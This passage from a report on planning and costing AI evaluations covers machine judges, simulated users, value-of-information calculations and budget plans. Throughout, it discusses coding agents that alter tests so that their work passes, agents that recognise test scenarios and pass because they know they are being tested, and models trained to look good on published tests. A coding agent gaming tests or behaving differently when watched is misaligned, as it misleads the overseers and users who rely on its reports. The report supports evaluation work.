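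n/N = √[(0.36/0.64) × (2/50)] = 0.15

or about one check in seven. For 1,000 rollouts, the institute would pay $2,000 for rollouts and $7,500 for 150 checks, $9,500 in total. The result is as precise as 329 rollouts graded entirely by people, which would cost about $17,100 including the rollouts. The judge therefore saves 44%, even though its own grades cost almost nothing.

If the institute reuses the capability study's transcripts to search for tampering, it pays only about $0.09 for the judge to read each one. The best share of transcripts for humans to check then changes to about one in 31.

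Each additional machine grade saves fewer human reviews, so the design with the fewest human reviews isn't necessarily the cheapest. In one of Kim's examples, a judge whose squared correlation with human grades (ρ²) is 0.70 is used to match the precision of 200 human reviews. With 2,000 machine-graded rollouts, 65 human reviews are enough, and no number of machine grades can reduce that below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60. At the institute's prices, the design with 2,000 rollouts and 65 reviews would cost $7,250, while about 600 rollouts and 78 reviews would give the same precision for $5,100.

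Kim points out that even a mediocre judge reduces the number of reviews needed. But a judge also takes work to set up, so Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4. He found that this gave the precision of about one and a half times as many human labels, while 0.2 gave little benefit. He also recommends at least 30 human labels per group, chosen at random and never used to tune the judge.

The institute won't know ρ in advance, and a small pilot may overestimate it. If the true value were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the same 1,000 rollouts and 150 checks would give an estimate only as precise as one from 216 human grades. The institute also has to keep checking after it finds a good judge, because *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that only a perfect judge would remove the need for continued human sampling.

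Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their methods on Chatbot Arena, a collection of side-by-side comparisons of chatbots' answers, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. Their expensive rater was a Gemini model that judged each comparison ten times, and their cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict the Gemini model's verdicts. They used the expensive rater mainly where the cheap one's predictions were uncertain, which took about 40% of the budget needed to get the same error with the expensive rater alone. Human verdicts may be harder to predict. The method also improved estimates on a question-answering dataset with human labels, but the best results came when both raters were models.

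### Why this fails for very rare behaviour

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that checking a fixed share of machine grades brings no benefit once the judge's average squared error roughly equals the variance of the human grades. For yes-or-no grades, the average squared error is the share of wrong grades.

The earlier judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. If an agent tampers in 1 run in 1,000, the judge grades about 1% of runs wrongly, while the variance of the true outcome is only about 0.1%, so the error is ten times too large. PPI++ would give the judge little weight, but ρ² is only about 0.07, so using the judge would help at most as much as adding 8% more human checks.

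A random sample of checks may also miss the judge's mistakes. With 30 checks, there is a 74% chance that people agree with this judge every time, in which case the correction would treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items, one with a false positive and one with a false negative, so that the calculation still allows for error.

People can read every flagged transcript, but that won't find the cases that weren't flagged. To rule out tampering in more than 1 in 1,000 unflagged transcripts, they would have to read 3,000 of them and find none, which would cost $150,000 at $50 each. Models can at least help choose where to look. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to rank prompts after a few runs and use the remaining budget on those most likely to have a hidden failure. This helps find examples but doesn't by itself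 give the overall rate.

### Simulated users

Some benchmarks have a model play the user who talks to the agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people, using the same agent and the same 165 customer-service tasks.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also scored each simulator's overall similarity to people from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

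Simulated users made the tasks easier by being polite and giving the agent everything it needed at the start. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. A prompt based on these findings made one simulator behave more like people in some respects, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

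The benchmark's automatic scoring often didn't match users' judgements either. Of the conversations it scored as failures, users considered 70.6% successful, and of those it scored as successes, they considered 33% failures or only partly successful.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The simulated users were least representative of speakers of African American Vernacular English or Indian English, so extra simulated conversations wouldn't make up for leaving these groups out of a study.

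Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents across many tasks, then repeating a smaller set of those tasks with people. They tested only customer service, and their participants were playing a role. Before using simulated programmers, the institute would have to compare them with real ones.

### Simulated survey respondents

Models can also answer questionnaires in place of people. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, cites studies in which models failed to reproduce opinion polls accurately. In psychology experiments, they seemed to produce more false findings than people did. The guide recommends collecting at least some real responses and supplementing them with simulated ones.

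*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of what replacing some survey respondents with model responses could save. A survey of 2,000 people at $8 each costs $16,000. A version with 500 people and 3,246 model responses at $0.002 each costs about $4,006, or 75% less. The model responses account for only $6.49 of that, so making them cheaper would save almost nothing more.

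The saving depends on how well the model predicts people's answers, and the design is invalid if a final check against human data fails. With double sampling, 500 people could match the precision of 2,000 only if real and simulated answers had a correlation of at least 0.87. The correlation will differ between questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier surveys to predict which questions models will answer badly, and assigns more human respondents to those.

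### Estimating time saved from transcripts

METR tried a cheaper alternative to its developer trials, using transcripts of 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR measured the time staff actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed something. Dividing the estimated time by the time spent gave a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

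Assuming a price of $0.09 per transcript, the judge would cost about $480, whereas participants' pay in METR's first developer trial came to about $74,000. However, METR describes its transcript estimates as a "soft upper bound" on the true productivity gain.

METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. If the 34 transcripts had been a random sample, double sampling would make the full set of 5,305 transcripts about as informative as 108 human estimates. METR did not use the human estimates to correct the judge's results. Most of the judge's estimates were higher than the human ones, so a correction would probably have lowered the estimated savings.

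The judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also read each session separately, so it could count work as successful even if the user undid or repeated it in the next session.

Better time estimates wouldn't solve the other problems. People use AI mostly where they expect it to help, and some of that work isn't worth much to them. In one person's sample, 3.5 of 8 pieces of work wouldn't have happened without AI, and that work accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done that day.

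The method also needs new checks whenever the data changes. Epoch AI adapted it to pull requests, using code changes instead of full transcripts, and warns that METR's validation doesn't directly apply to this version. METR has not yet compared transcript estimates with a randomised trial of the same work, which would be the best test of whether the estimates can replace such trials.

### Three ways to scale up

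When evaluators say that a measurement "scales", they may mean that it can cover more runs, more model versions, or more settings and populations. The table shows how much the costs of these differ under the institute's earlier assumptions.

| Measurement | One more observation | One more model version | One more setting or population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | $1.60 | $6,400 | $2,400 to time people on an eight-hour task |
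| Propensity test | $2 | $6,000 | $450 to build and review a scenario |
| Developer trial | $300 | $360,000 in pay | $360,000 in pay |
| One firm's records | $0.56 | $21,300 for six months, if the firm adopts the new version | Up to $139,300 for another firm |

Capability tests, propensity tests and studies of existing records scale well to more runs, but trials don't, because each extra observation takes up a developer's time.

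Capability and propensity tests also scale well to new model versions, at least until models saturate the benchmark or learn to recognise the scenarios. Tests that depend on human graders are an exception. The EuroExec team says that adding newer models becomes less feasible as it loses access to the original experts, and a new group of graders would give different scores. A firm's records can cover a new version only once the firm uses it, and teams may use several versions at once.

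New settings and populations are the hardest to add. Propensity tests are easier to extend because models can draft new scenarios, but people still have to check that they are realistic. For capability tests, each new long task needs its own human baselines. Field data can cover a great deal of work but only a narrow group of people. For example, Anthropic analysed seven months of Claude Code sessions and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%, but the data included only people who use one company's agent. Surveys reach a wider population most easily, and the Census Bureau can add a question about AI to a survey that thousands of firms already answer. The answers can show how many firms use coding agents, but not how often those agents tamper with tests.

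## Working out what a measurement is worth

Studying a firm's records costs about $0.56 per observation and a developer trial costs $300, but these prices don't show which study the institute should pay for. A measurement earns back its cost by leading someone to a better decision, and the value of information is the expected gain from that decision before subtracting the cost of the measurement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the reduction in expected loss if people use the information optimally, so anyone who misreads or ignores the results will gain less.

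To calculate it, an evaluator needs to know:

- the decision that someone has to make
- the possible states of the world that matter to the decision
- the loss from each wrong choice in each state
- the results that would change the choice.

### Allowing or restricting an agent

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to allow or restrict a new coding agent that has a 20% chance of being harmful. Allowing a harmful agent costs $50 million, and restricting a harmless one costs $5 million. Allowing a harmless agent or restricting a harmful one costs nothing.

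| Choice | Loss if harmful (20%) | Loss if harmless (80%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $50 million | 0 | $10 million |
| Restrict | 0 | $5 million | $4 million |

Without a test, the regulator should restrict the agent and accept an expected loss of $4 million. A perfect test would remove that loss, so no test can be worth more than $4 million. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this maximum the expected value of perfect information. The expected value of sample information is the value of a particular dataset.

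Now suppose the institute offers a test that catches 90% of harmful agents (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). The regulator restricts agents that fail the test and allows those that pass. The expected loss is

harmful agents that pass: 0.20 × 0.10 × $50 million = $1.0 million

harmless agents that fail: 0.80 × 0.10 × $5 million = $0.4 million

or $1.4 million in total. The test is therefore worth $4 million − $1.4 million = $2.6 million.

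If the sensitivity is only 60%, the loss from harmful agents that pass rises to 0.20 × 0.40 × $50 million = $4 million, and the total is $4.4 million. That is worse than restricting every agent without a test. Even after a pass, the agent still has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the regulator should only allow it if the chance is below

5 / (5 + 50) = 9.1%

The regulator should restrict the agent whether it passes or fails the weaker test, so that test is worth nothing. Even if the test raised no false alarms, the expected loss would still be $4 million, the same as without a test. At the original specificity, the test is worth something only if its sensitivity is above 64%, and each percentage point above that adds $100,000 to its value.

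This conclusion depends on the estimated losses. If allowing a harmful agent cost $40 million instead of $50 million, the weaker test would be worth $400,000. The conclusion also depends on the regulator being free to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that the practical value of tests for dangerous capabilities depends on whether the findings inform deployment decisions.

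### When the weaker test is useful

The table shows how the value of both tests changes with the regulator's initial estimate of the risk, which statisticians call the prior. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Chance of harm before testing | Choice without a test | Loss without a test | Value with 60% sensitivity | Value with 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Allow | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
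| 5% | Allow | 2.50 | 1.03 | 1.78 |
| 10% | Restrict | 4.50 | 2.05 | 3.55 |
| 15% | Restrict | 4.25 | 0.83 | 3.08 |
| 20% | Restrict | 4.00 | 0 | 2.60 |
| 50% | Restrict | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |

Doctors use the same reasoning when they have to decide whether to treat a patient who may have tuberculosis. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for the two probabilities between which a test can change the decision. For the regulator, they are

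lower limit = (1 − Sp) × R / [(1 − Sp) × R + Se × A]

upper limit = Sp × R / [Sp × R + (1 − Se) × A]

where Se is the sensitivity, Sp the specificity, R the cost of restricting a harmless agent and A the cost of allowing a harmful one. The weaker test can change the decision when the prior is between 1.6% and 18.4%, and the stronger one when it is between 1.1% and 47.4%. Near these limits a test is worth very little. With a prior of 18%, for example, the weaker test is worth only $90,000.

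Two weak tests can be useful together even when the first alone isn't. If the agent passes the first, its chance of being harmful falls from 20% to 10%, and another test is worth $2.05 million. The agent has an 80% chance of passing the first test, so the pair is worth 0.80 × $2.05 million = $1.64 million. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If a harmful agent passes both because it recognises that it is being tested, the second test adds nothing.

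People's intuitions about a decision may not match the losses they would state. According to de Rooij and colleagues, most doctors say they would treat a patient for tuberculosis only if the chance of disease was at least 20% to 50%, while calculations based on the harms of the disease and its treatment put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. An evaluator should therefore ask the regulator both how bad each kind of mistake would be and what chance of harm would lead them to restrict an agent. A regulator who would allow any agent with less than a 30% chance of harm is treating the release of a harmful agent as only 2.3 times as bad as a needless restriction, not ten times.

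### What it costs to wait

The calculation so far assumes that the result arrives at once. Suppose instead that the losses build up evenly over a year and the agent stays restricted during the test. The test with 90% sensitivity takes six months, so it can improve the decision for only half the year and is worth $1.3 million. A test with 80% sensitivity that takes one month is worth about $1.47 million, because the regulator can use the result for eleven months.

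*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to test the toxicity of a hypothetical chemical that could affect 350 million people. A $5,000 test takes a year, while a $5 million test takes five years and gives a more precise estimate. The regulator restricts the chemical only when confident that the risk is above a fixed limit. If both tests gave immediate results, the slow test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion. Once the cost of waiting is subtracted, the quick test is worth more, at $28.9 billion compared with $23.1 billion.

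When the same regulator already knew more about the chemical's toxicity, the slow test gave the larger net benefit because it was more likely to settle the question. The quick test still had a much higher return per dollar, largely because it costs a thousandth as much. Net benefit matters more than return per dollar for a single important decision, but return per dollar matters when the budget has to cover many chemicals. The US inventory that Hagiwara and colleagues cite lists more than 86,000.

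### Dividing a sample among groups

Once the institute has decided to run a study, it has to decide whom to include, and some people cost far more to study than others. The standard rule for dividing a sample among groups is

n_h ∝ W_h × S_h / √c_h

where n_h is the number of people sampled from group h, W_h the group's share of the population, S_h the standard deviation of results within the group, and c_h the cost per person. One more person from group h reduces the variance of the overall average by about W_h² × S_h² / n_h². The estimate is most precise when the last dollar reduces the variance equally in every group, which gives the rule.

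Suppose the institute wants to know how often programmers fail to notice an altered test. Half of the programmers work on open-source software and cost $10 each to study. The other half work on medical devices and cost $1,000 each. If results vary equally within both groups, the institute should study a tenth as many medical programmers, because the best sample size is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per person, and √100 = 10. With $110,000, it would study 1,000 open-source programmers for $10,000 and 100 medical programmers for $100,000.

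Sampling 109 people from each group would cost the same, but the variance of the estimate would be 67% higher. It would also be 67% higher if the institute spent $55,000 on each group. Leaving out the medical programmers would be much cheaper, but the institute would know nothing about half the population.

### Comparing different kinds of study

The rule minimises the error in one average, so it can't divide the budget between capability, propensity and field impact. A task success rate, a tampering rate and the number of defects per release don't combine into an average, and there is no population share W_h to assign to capability. If the institute applied the rule anyway, with rollouts at $2, developer tasks at $300 and everything else equal, it would buy one developer task for every 12 rollouts, regardless of what the regulator needed to know.

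The institute can still compare the studies by how much each would reduce the regulator's expected loss. Suppose the agent is harmful only if it often alters tests (a 40% chance) and firms' reviewers usually miss the changes (a 50% chance). If these are independent, the chance of harm is again 20%.

| What the regulator learns for certain | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.0 million | 0 |
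| Whether the agent often alters tests | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Whether reviewers usually miss the changes | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Both | 0 | $4.0 million |

The $1.0 million is the expected loss averaged over the propensity study's two possible results. If the study shows that the agent rarely alters tests, the regulator can allow it without loss. If the study shows that it often alters them, the chance of harm rises to 50%, and the regulator restricts the agent at an expected loss of 0.50 × $5 million = $2.5 million. The second result occurs 40% of the time, so the average is 0.40 × $2.5 million = $1.0 million.

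The values of the two studies can't be added together, because running one leaves less to learn from the other. Once the regulator knows how often the agent alters tests, the value of the field study falls from $2.5 million to at most $1.0 million. In this example, the institute should run the cheaper propensity study first and pay for the field study only if the agent often alters tests. A capability test would be worth buying if it changed one of the two probabilities, for example by showing that the agent gets stuck so rarely that it has little reason to alter tests.

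### Screening with a cheap test

An institute with many agents to check could give each one a cheap test and run the expensive test only on those that fail it. This works if the cheap test rarely misses an agent that the expensive one would catch. If the screen catches a share s₁ of harmful agents, and the full test catches a share s₂ of those sent to it, the chance of missing a harmful agent is

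1 − s₁ × s₂

With s₁ = 0.95 and s₂ = 0.90, the chance of a miss is 14.5%, compared with 10% for the full test alone. The multiplication assumes that the tests make independent mistakes. If the screen misses only agents that would have passed the full test, the chance of a miss stays at 10%. If it misses only agents that the full test would have caught, the chance rises to 15%.

The table uses the regulator's losses and the earlier prior of 20%. The screen runs each of the institute's 300 scenarios once, which costs $600, and is assumed to flag 30% of harmless agents. The full test costs $21,000, the same as the propensity study's cost per model. It is assumed to have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

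| Share of harmful agents caught by the screen | Chance of a miss over both stages | Testing cost per agent | Expected loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 10% | $21,000 | $1.40 million |
| 80% | 28% | $9,000 | $2.92 million |
| 95% | 14.5% | $9,630 | $1.57 million |
| 99% | 10.9% | $9,798 | $1.21 million |

A screen that catches 95% of harmful agents saves about $11,000 in testing but adds $170,000 to the expected loss. A screen has to catch about 97% to beat giving every agent the full test. One that catches 99% has a lower expected loss than the full test alone because a harmless agent has to fail two tests before the regulator restricts it.

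A screening test can be less sensitive and still be worth using when the institute can't afford to give every agent the full test. With $1 million and 100 agents, the institute could fully test 47 and leave the rest restricted, which would reduce the total expected loss by about $122 million. Screening all 100 with the 95% sensitive test costs $963,000 and reduces the loss by $243 million. The 80% sensitive screen reduces it by only $108 million, less than fully testing 47 agents does. A screen needs a sensitivity of about 82% to match fully testing 47.

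The institute would struggle to show that a screen catches 97% of harmful agents. By the rule of three, it would have to try the screen on about 100 agents known to be harmful without a single miss, and it is unlikely to have that many. A practical check is to give the full test to a random sample of the agents that pass the screen.

Screening agents with a questionnaire that asks whether they would alter a test costs almost nothing, but *Stated values revealed habits* argues against this approach in another field, animal welfare. It considers that field's first benchmarks probably invalid, since they asked about general values in toy dilemmas, and recommends testing behaviour in realistic tasks even though this costs considerably more.

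Screening is safer when the aim is to choose a good agent, because a firm loses little by buying the second-best one. Srinivasan and Menzies found that successive halving, with a quarter of the full testing budget, picked the best affordable coding agent only 60.5% of the time, but its choices scored on average only 1.4 percentage points below the best. The risk is greater for a regulator, which can lose $50 million by allowing a harmful agent.

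### Testing every release

Another advantage of cheap tests is that the institute can repeat them whenever a developer releases a new version. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) found that the measured reliability of an AI agent that conducts job interviews changed even between software updates. They used reviewers' scores for 2,611 interviews between March and August 2026. Their estimates suggest that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether reliability had changed as much as it had after the largest update. That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks.

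Under some simplifying assumptions, Zhang and Esposito give the best number of weeks between evaluations as

h = √[2c / (κ × q)]

where c is the cost of one evaluation, q the variance that the agent's unexplained changes add each week, and κ the loss from each unit of uncertainty. If the evaluation becomes four times cheaper, the firm should run it twice as often, which halves its total spending on evaluation.

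Repeated tests can also give early warning. Reviewers' average score for a pre-release version of the interviewing agent fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June, while scores for the version in public use stayed flat. The firm had these scores weeks before its next public update. A one-off field study couldn't have shown the decline, and a year-long trial would have finished too late.

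A change of reviewers can distort a trend, just as the Census Bureau's change of wording did. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's improvement of 0.53 over the five months. Without overlapping batches, the firm could have mistaken a stricter reviewer for a worse agent. A provider's update to a model judge can distort a trend in the same way. *Toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay from the research lab Transluce, points out that many behaviour evaluations cover only one point in time or one developer's models. Repeating the same test on every developer's releases would fill that gap.

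Cheap tests can produce a lot of data on a question that has little effect on any decision. Zhang and Esposito prove in their model that evaluation has no value if the firm's repairs can't depend on the results. Their firm received new findings about every two weeks but changed the public version only three times in five months, and no entry in its change log cites an evaluation. The firm may have been short of engineers, or it may have combined many repairs into a few updates. If it was short of engineers, hiring one would have been worth more than running another round of tests.

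The same thing can happen with published results. Srinivasan and Menzies compared agents on seven benchmarks and found 35 cases where a more expensive agent scored higher than the next cheapest contender. In 27 of them, the difference could have been due to chance, so a firm still wouldn't know whether it was worth paying more. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes reading a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a model. It contained 120 pages and many statistics, but the best defence nostalgebraist could find for releasing the model was that Anthropic might have had other reasons. This is one reader's view, but it suggests a check. Before paying for another round of tests, the institute can ask the regulator to write down which result would change the decision. If no plausible result would, the institute should not pay for the tests.

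### Are behaviour tests undersupplied?

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, argued in a 2026 essay that safety researchers should put much more effort into behaviour evaluations, his broader term for propensity measurements. He gave three reasons. Capabilities will almost certainly keep rising, but behaviour depends more on what developers choose to train, so public scores can do more to change it. Developers already have commercial reasons to measure capabilities, but less reason to publish results on behaviour that helps them at users' expense, such as flattery that keeps people talking. Capability tests also have the side effect of helping developers make models more capable, and getting a model's best performance often means building better scaffolds.

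The regulator's calculation leaves out developers' incentives. A public tampering score might lead a developer to retrain its agent even if the regulator's decision stays the same. But developers could train their models to do well on the published tests without behaving better elsewhere. If that reduced a test's sensitivity from 90% to 60%, its value in the regulator's example would fall from $2.6 million to zero. Capability tests are less vulnerable to this kind of deliberate concealment, since a model can't easily fake an ability it doesn't have.

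Whether behaviour tests are undersupplied is harder to establish, because Steinhardt gives no figures for spending on either kind. Developers have in fact supplied several important tools, such as Petri, Bloom and OpenAI's replays of real conversations. The Transluce essay supports a narrower version of his claim, that few tests are comparable across developers and over time, but it isn't independent evidence because his own organisation published it and he commented on a draft.

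*What's the deal with evals* lends some support to the claim about side effects, arguing that new evaluations encourage races between AI companies by giving them more charts to improve on. The most detailed reply, Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), predates Steinhardt's essay. Christiano, who supported the creation of the team that became METR, argued that people inside AI companies already understand their models fairly well, so public information mostly helps policymakers and other outsiders. He also thought that companies were already pushing so hard that extra excitement would speed them up only a little. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

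Christiano also guessed that speeding up AI agents by one day now would slow later progress by half a day, because developers would have fewer easy improvements left. He guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now. On those numbers, the later delay makes up for the day lost now (0.5 × 2 = 1). But he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible for the later delay, and at 0 nothing makes up for the lost day. He also thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. That looks wrong now that cheating can dominate METR's estimate for a leading model.

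A commenter in *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain* suggests a simpler reply. If AI companies already have internal benchmarks, they learn little from a public one, which mainly informs everyone else. Steinhardt cites the companies' own testing as a reason to expect little benefit from outside capability tests, but it is also a reason to expect little harm from them. His objection is strongest when an outside group builds something the companies lack, such as a better scaffold, and the group could reduce that harm by publishing the scores without the scaffold.

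The best reason to run another capability test is therefore that someone needs an answer that nobody outside the companies has. That probably applies to tests of programming tasks longer than 16 hours, which METR can't measure reliably, but probably not to another test of short coding tasks.

Measurement of test tampering is also less clearly undersupplied than measurement of flattery. Customers who pay for working code lose out when an agent alters the tests, so developers have a commercial reason to find and fix the problem themselves. They have much less reason to publish a comparison in which their own agent does worse than a competitor's, but an independent institute could publish one.

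## Dividing a fixed budget among the three

The regulator's losses help show which study is worth more, but the institute also has to fit its studies into $1 million and twelve months. Some take days and others most of the year, so it has to plan when to start each one as well as how much to spend on it.

### Decisions and dates

The institute should first find out who will use the results and by when. Suppose three decisions are coming up:

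| Decision | Due at the end of | Study that could change it | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which coding agents a government department buys | Month 3 | Capability test | Month 2 |
| Whether a regulator restricts an agent that alters tests | Month 6 | Propensity study | Month 3 |
| Whether firms must have a person review AI-written code | Month 12 | Developer trial | Month 1 |

The trial has to start first because it takes the whole year. If the institute waits for its benchmark results and starts the trial in month 4, defects will have only one month to appear.

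The institute can start the trial early and still largely follow the earlier advice to run the propensity study first and pay for field work only if the agent often alters tests. Design and recruitment cost $49,000 over the first four months, and the developers' $360,000 isn't due until they start work in month 5. By then the institute will have its first propensity results and can still cancel the trial.

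### The smallest useful version

Each study has a first stage that can show whether the rest is worth buying:

| Study | First stage | Cost | Reason to stop or change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | One pass over ten models | $8,000 | The scores already settle the buyer's choice |
| Propensity | 30 scenarios, ten runs of each with ten models | $21,000 | Judges easily tell the scenarios from real work |
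| Developer trial | Design and the first ten developers | $101,000 | Developers refuse to work without AI or hold back tasks |
| One firm's records | Tracing 50 old bug reports | $10,000 | Most reports can't be traced to a code change |

Together these stages cost $140,000, or 14% of the budget. The first two also produce usable results. With ρ = 0.1, 300 runs over 30 scenarios with no tampering would only rule out tampering rates above about 1.9%, but that is enough to catch an agent that tampers often. Ten developers are enough to show whether the trial is workable, but they provide almost no information about defects.

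### Half a trial

Halving the trial's budget would leave $279,750. Design and analysis would still cost $80,000, and each developer costs about $8,000 in recruitment, pay, supervision and follow-up, so the institute could afford 25 developers instead of 60. The trial's chance of detecting a rise in defects from 10% to 16% of tasks would fall from about 80% to about 46%.

Suppose a harmful agent causes exactly that rise and a harmless one causes none. The regulator has the same losses and the same 20% prior as before, and restricts an agent only if the rise is statistically significant. A harmless agent then has a 2.5% chance of looking harmful, and the expected losses are

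full trial: 0.20 × 0.20 × $50 million + 0.80 × 0.025 × $5 million = $2.1 million

half trial: 0.20 × 0.54 × $50 million + 0.80 × 0.025 × $5 million = $5.5 million

Without a trial, the regulator would restrict the agent and expect to lose $4 million. The full trial is therefore worth $1.9 million and the half-sized one is worth nothing.

The regulator could recover much of the value by accepting weaker evidence. If it restricted any agent whose users had a defect rate at least two percentage points higher, the half-sized trial would be worth about $2.0 million, which is more than half of the full trial's value of about $3.2 million. But a regulator who has to defend its restrictions in court may not be free to use such a rule, so before shrinking the trial, the institute should ask what evidence the regulator would act on.

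### Records that nobody kept

Once every team at a firm uses the agent, the institute can't collect any more pre-adoption defect figures there, whatever its budget.

This is less of a problem if the firm already keeps good records. Code histories go back years, and a later study can still use them. Firms usually don't record details such as which change caused a defect or how long a reviewer spent on each change. Recording these for a few months before adoption might take 100 staff hours, or $10,000. The institute should consider paying for this even if it has no money for a field study this year, because it would keep a later one possible.

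### Three plans

| Plan | Capability | Propensity | Field trial | Total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $64,000 | $210,000 (ten models, 1 in 1,000) | $560,000 | $834,000 | $166,000 |
| B | $64,000 | $750,000 (ten models, 1 in 10,000) | None | $814,000 | $186,000 |
| C | $64,000 | $270,000 (two models, 1 in 10,000) | $560,000 | $894,000 | $106,000 |

The capability, propensity and field sections explain how these costs were worked out. The rates in brackets are those a clean record would rule out if every run were independent.

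Plan A suits an institute that has to inform all three decisions. The institute can use it to compare ten agents, find any that tamper fairly often, and estimate whether developers produce more defects when they use AI. The plan can't show whether tampering causes those defects, and it gives little information about behaviour rarer than 1 in 1,000.

Plan B is for a regulator that needs strong evidence that all ten agents almost never tamper. The need for such evidence depends on how much code the agents write. The company in He and colleagues' study would merge about 37,800 AI-written changes in six months. A tampering rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 38 altered tests in that time, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 about four. The difference between these rates hardly matters if reviewers catch nearly all the altered tests. Plan B includes no study of whether they do.

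The extra $540,000 in plan B also adds less information than it seems to. A clean record of 30,000 runs per model would rule out an average rate above 1 in 10,000 in the 300 scenarios tested. But the regulator also wants to know about other situations, and for that purpose, with ρ = 0.1, the runs are equivalent to only about 2,750 independent ones. The upper bound for similar situations would fall from 1.9 in 1,000 under plan A to 1.1 in 1,000 under plan B. Spending the $540,000 instead on about 830 new scenarios with ten runs each would lower the bound to 0.5 in 1,000.

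Plan C makes sense when two agents matter much more than the other eight, for example because a hospital has to choose between them. The eight get only a rough check. If the capability study leaves its test files unlocked, a judge can read the eight agents' 32,000 transcripts for about $2,900, but the transcripts come from a benchmark that the agents may recognise. The limit on what 300 scenarios can show also applies here.

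Unless a regulator or buyer has made a specific request, plan A is the best of the three. Its trial is the part most likely to fail. If developers won't work without AI, the institute can spend the trial's money on firms' records instead.

### The next dollar and the reserve

After the first stages, the institute should compare how much the same additional spending would improve each study. The remaining seven capability passes would cost $56,000 and make each score only modestly more precise. The same money would buy 86 more scenarios, which would let the institute rule out tampering rates above 1.5 in 1,000, instead of 1.9. Or it would pay for seven more developers, which would hardly change the smallest rise in defects that the trial can detect.

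None of these improvements is obviously worth $56,000. If the buyer's two preferred agents are ten points apart, extra passes are unlikely to change the choice. The institute would do better to put the money towards a study of one firm's records, which costs about $139,000 and could show what happens after an agent alters a test.

The amounts left over in the three plans must still cover pay for someone to run the capability and propensity studies. A half-time engineer working 800 hours at $100 an hour would cost $80,000, leaving $86,000 in plan A, $106,000 in plan B and $26,000 in plan C. In plan B, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would also wrongly flag about 3,000 of the 300,000 runs. Reading each of those for 15 minutes would cost another $75,000, leaving $31,000.

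The institute needs this reserve. If the price of testing frontier models triples during the year, the capability study will cost another $53,000. If 12 of the 60 developers drop out, replacing them could cost up to $96,000. Plan A can cover the price increase, but not both. Running four capability passes instead of eight would free another $32,000.

The reserve also becomes less flexible as the year goes on. In month 9 the institute can still buy rollouts or more months of a firm's records, but it's too late to recruit another group of developers and wait for defects to appear. The institute should decide by about month 4 whether to spend any of the reserve on people.

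### Sharing instruments and results

All three plans charge the full $150,000 for scenarios and checking to a single year. If the scenarios stay useful for a second year, testing ten new models will cost only $60,000. Three institutes could also write 100 scenarios each and exchange them, so each would have 300 for about $50,000. Under plan A, the $100,000 saved would more than double the reserve left after paying the engineer.

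Evaluators already share some of this work. METR's standard format lets research groups exchange agent tasks, and the UK's AI Security Institute was using it when the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended it to applicants. SecureBio (2026), which assesses biological threats, had already won a contract from the US government when it announced that it would develop evaluations for the European Commission. The US government and the Commission may still both pay for similar tests, but SecureBio brings experience from the first contract to the second.

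Sharing scenarios also has risks. Each extra copy makes a scenario more likely to end up in training data, and if all three institutes use the same scenarios, they will all miss the same failures. The institutes could share most scenarios and each keep a private set to check whether models do suspiciously well on the shared ones.

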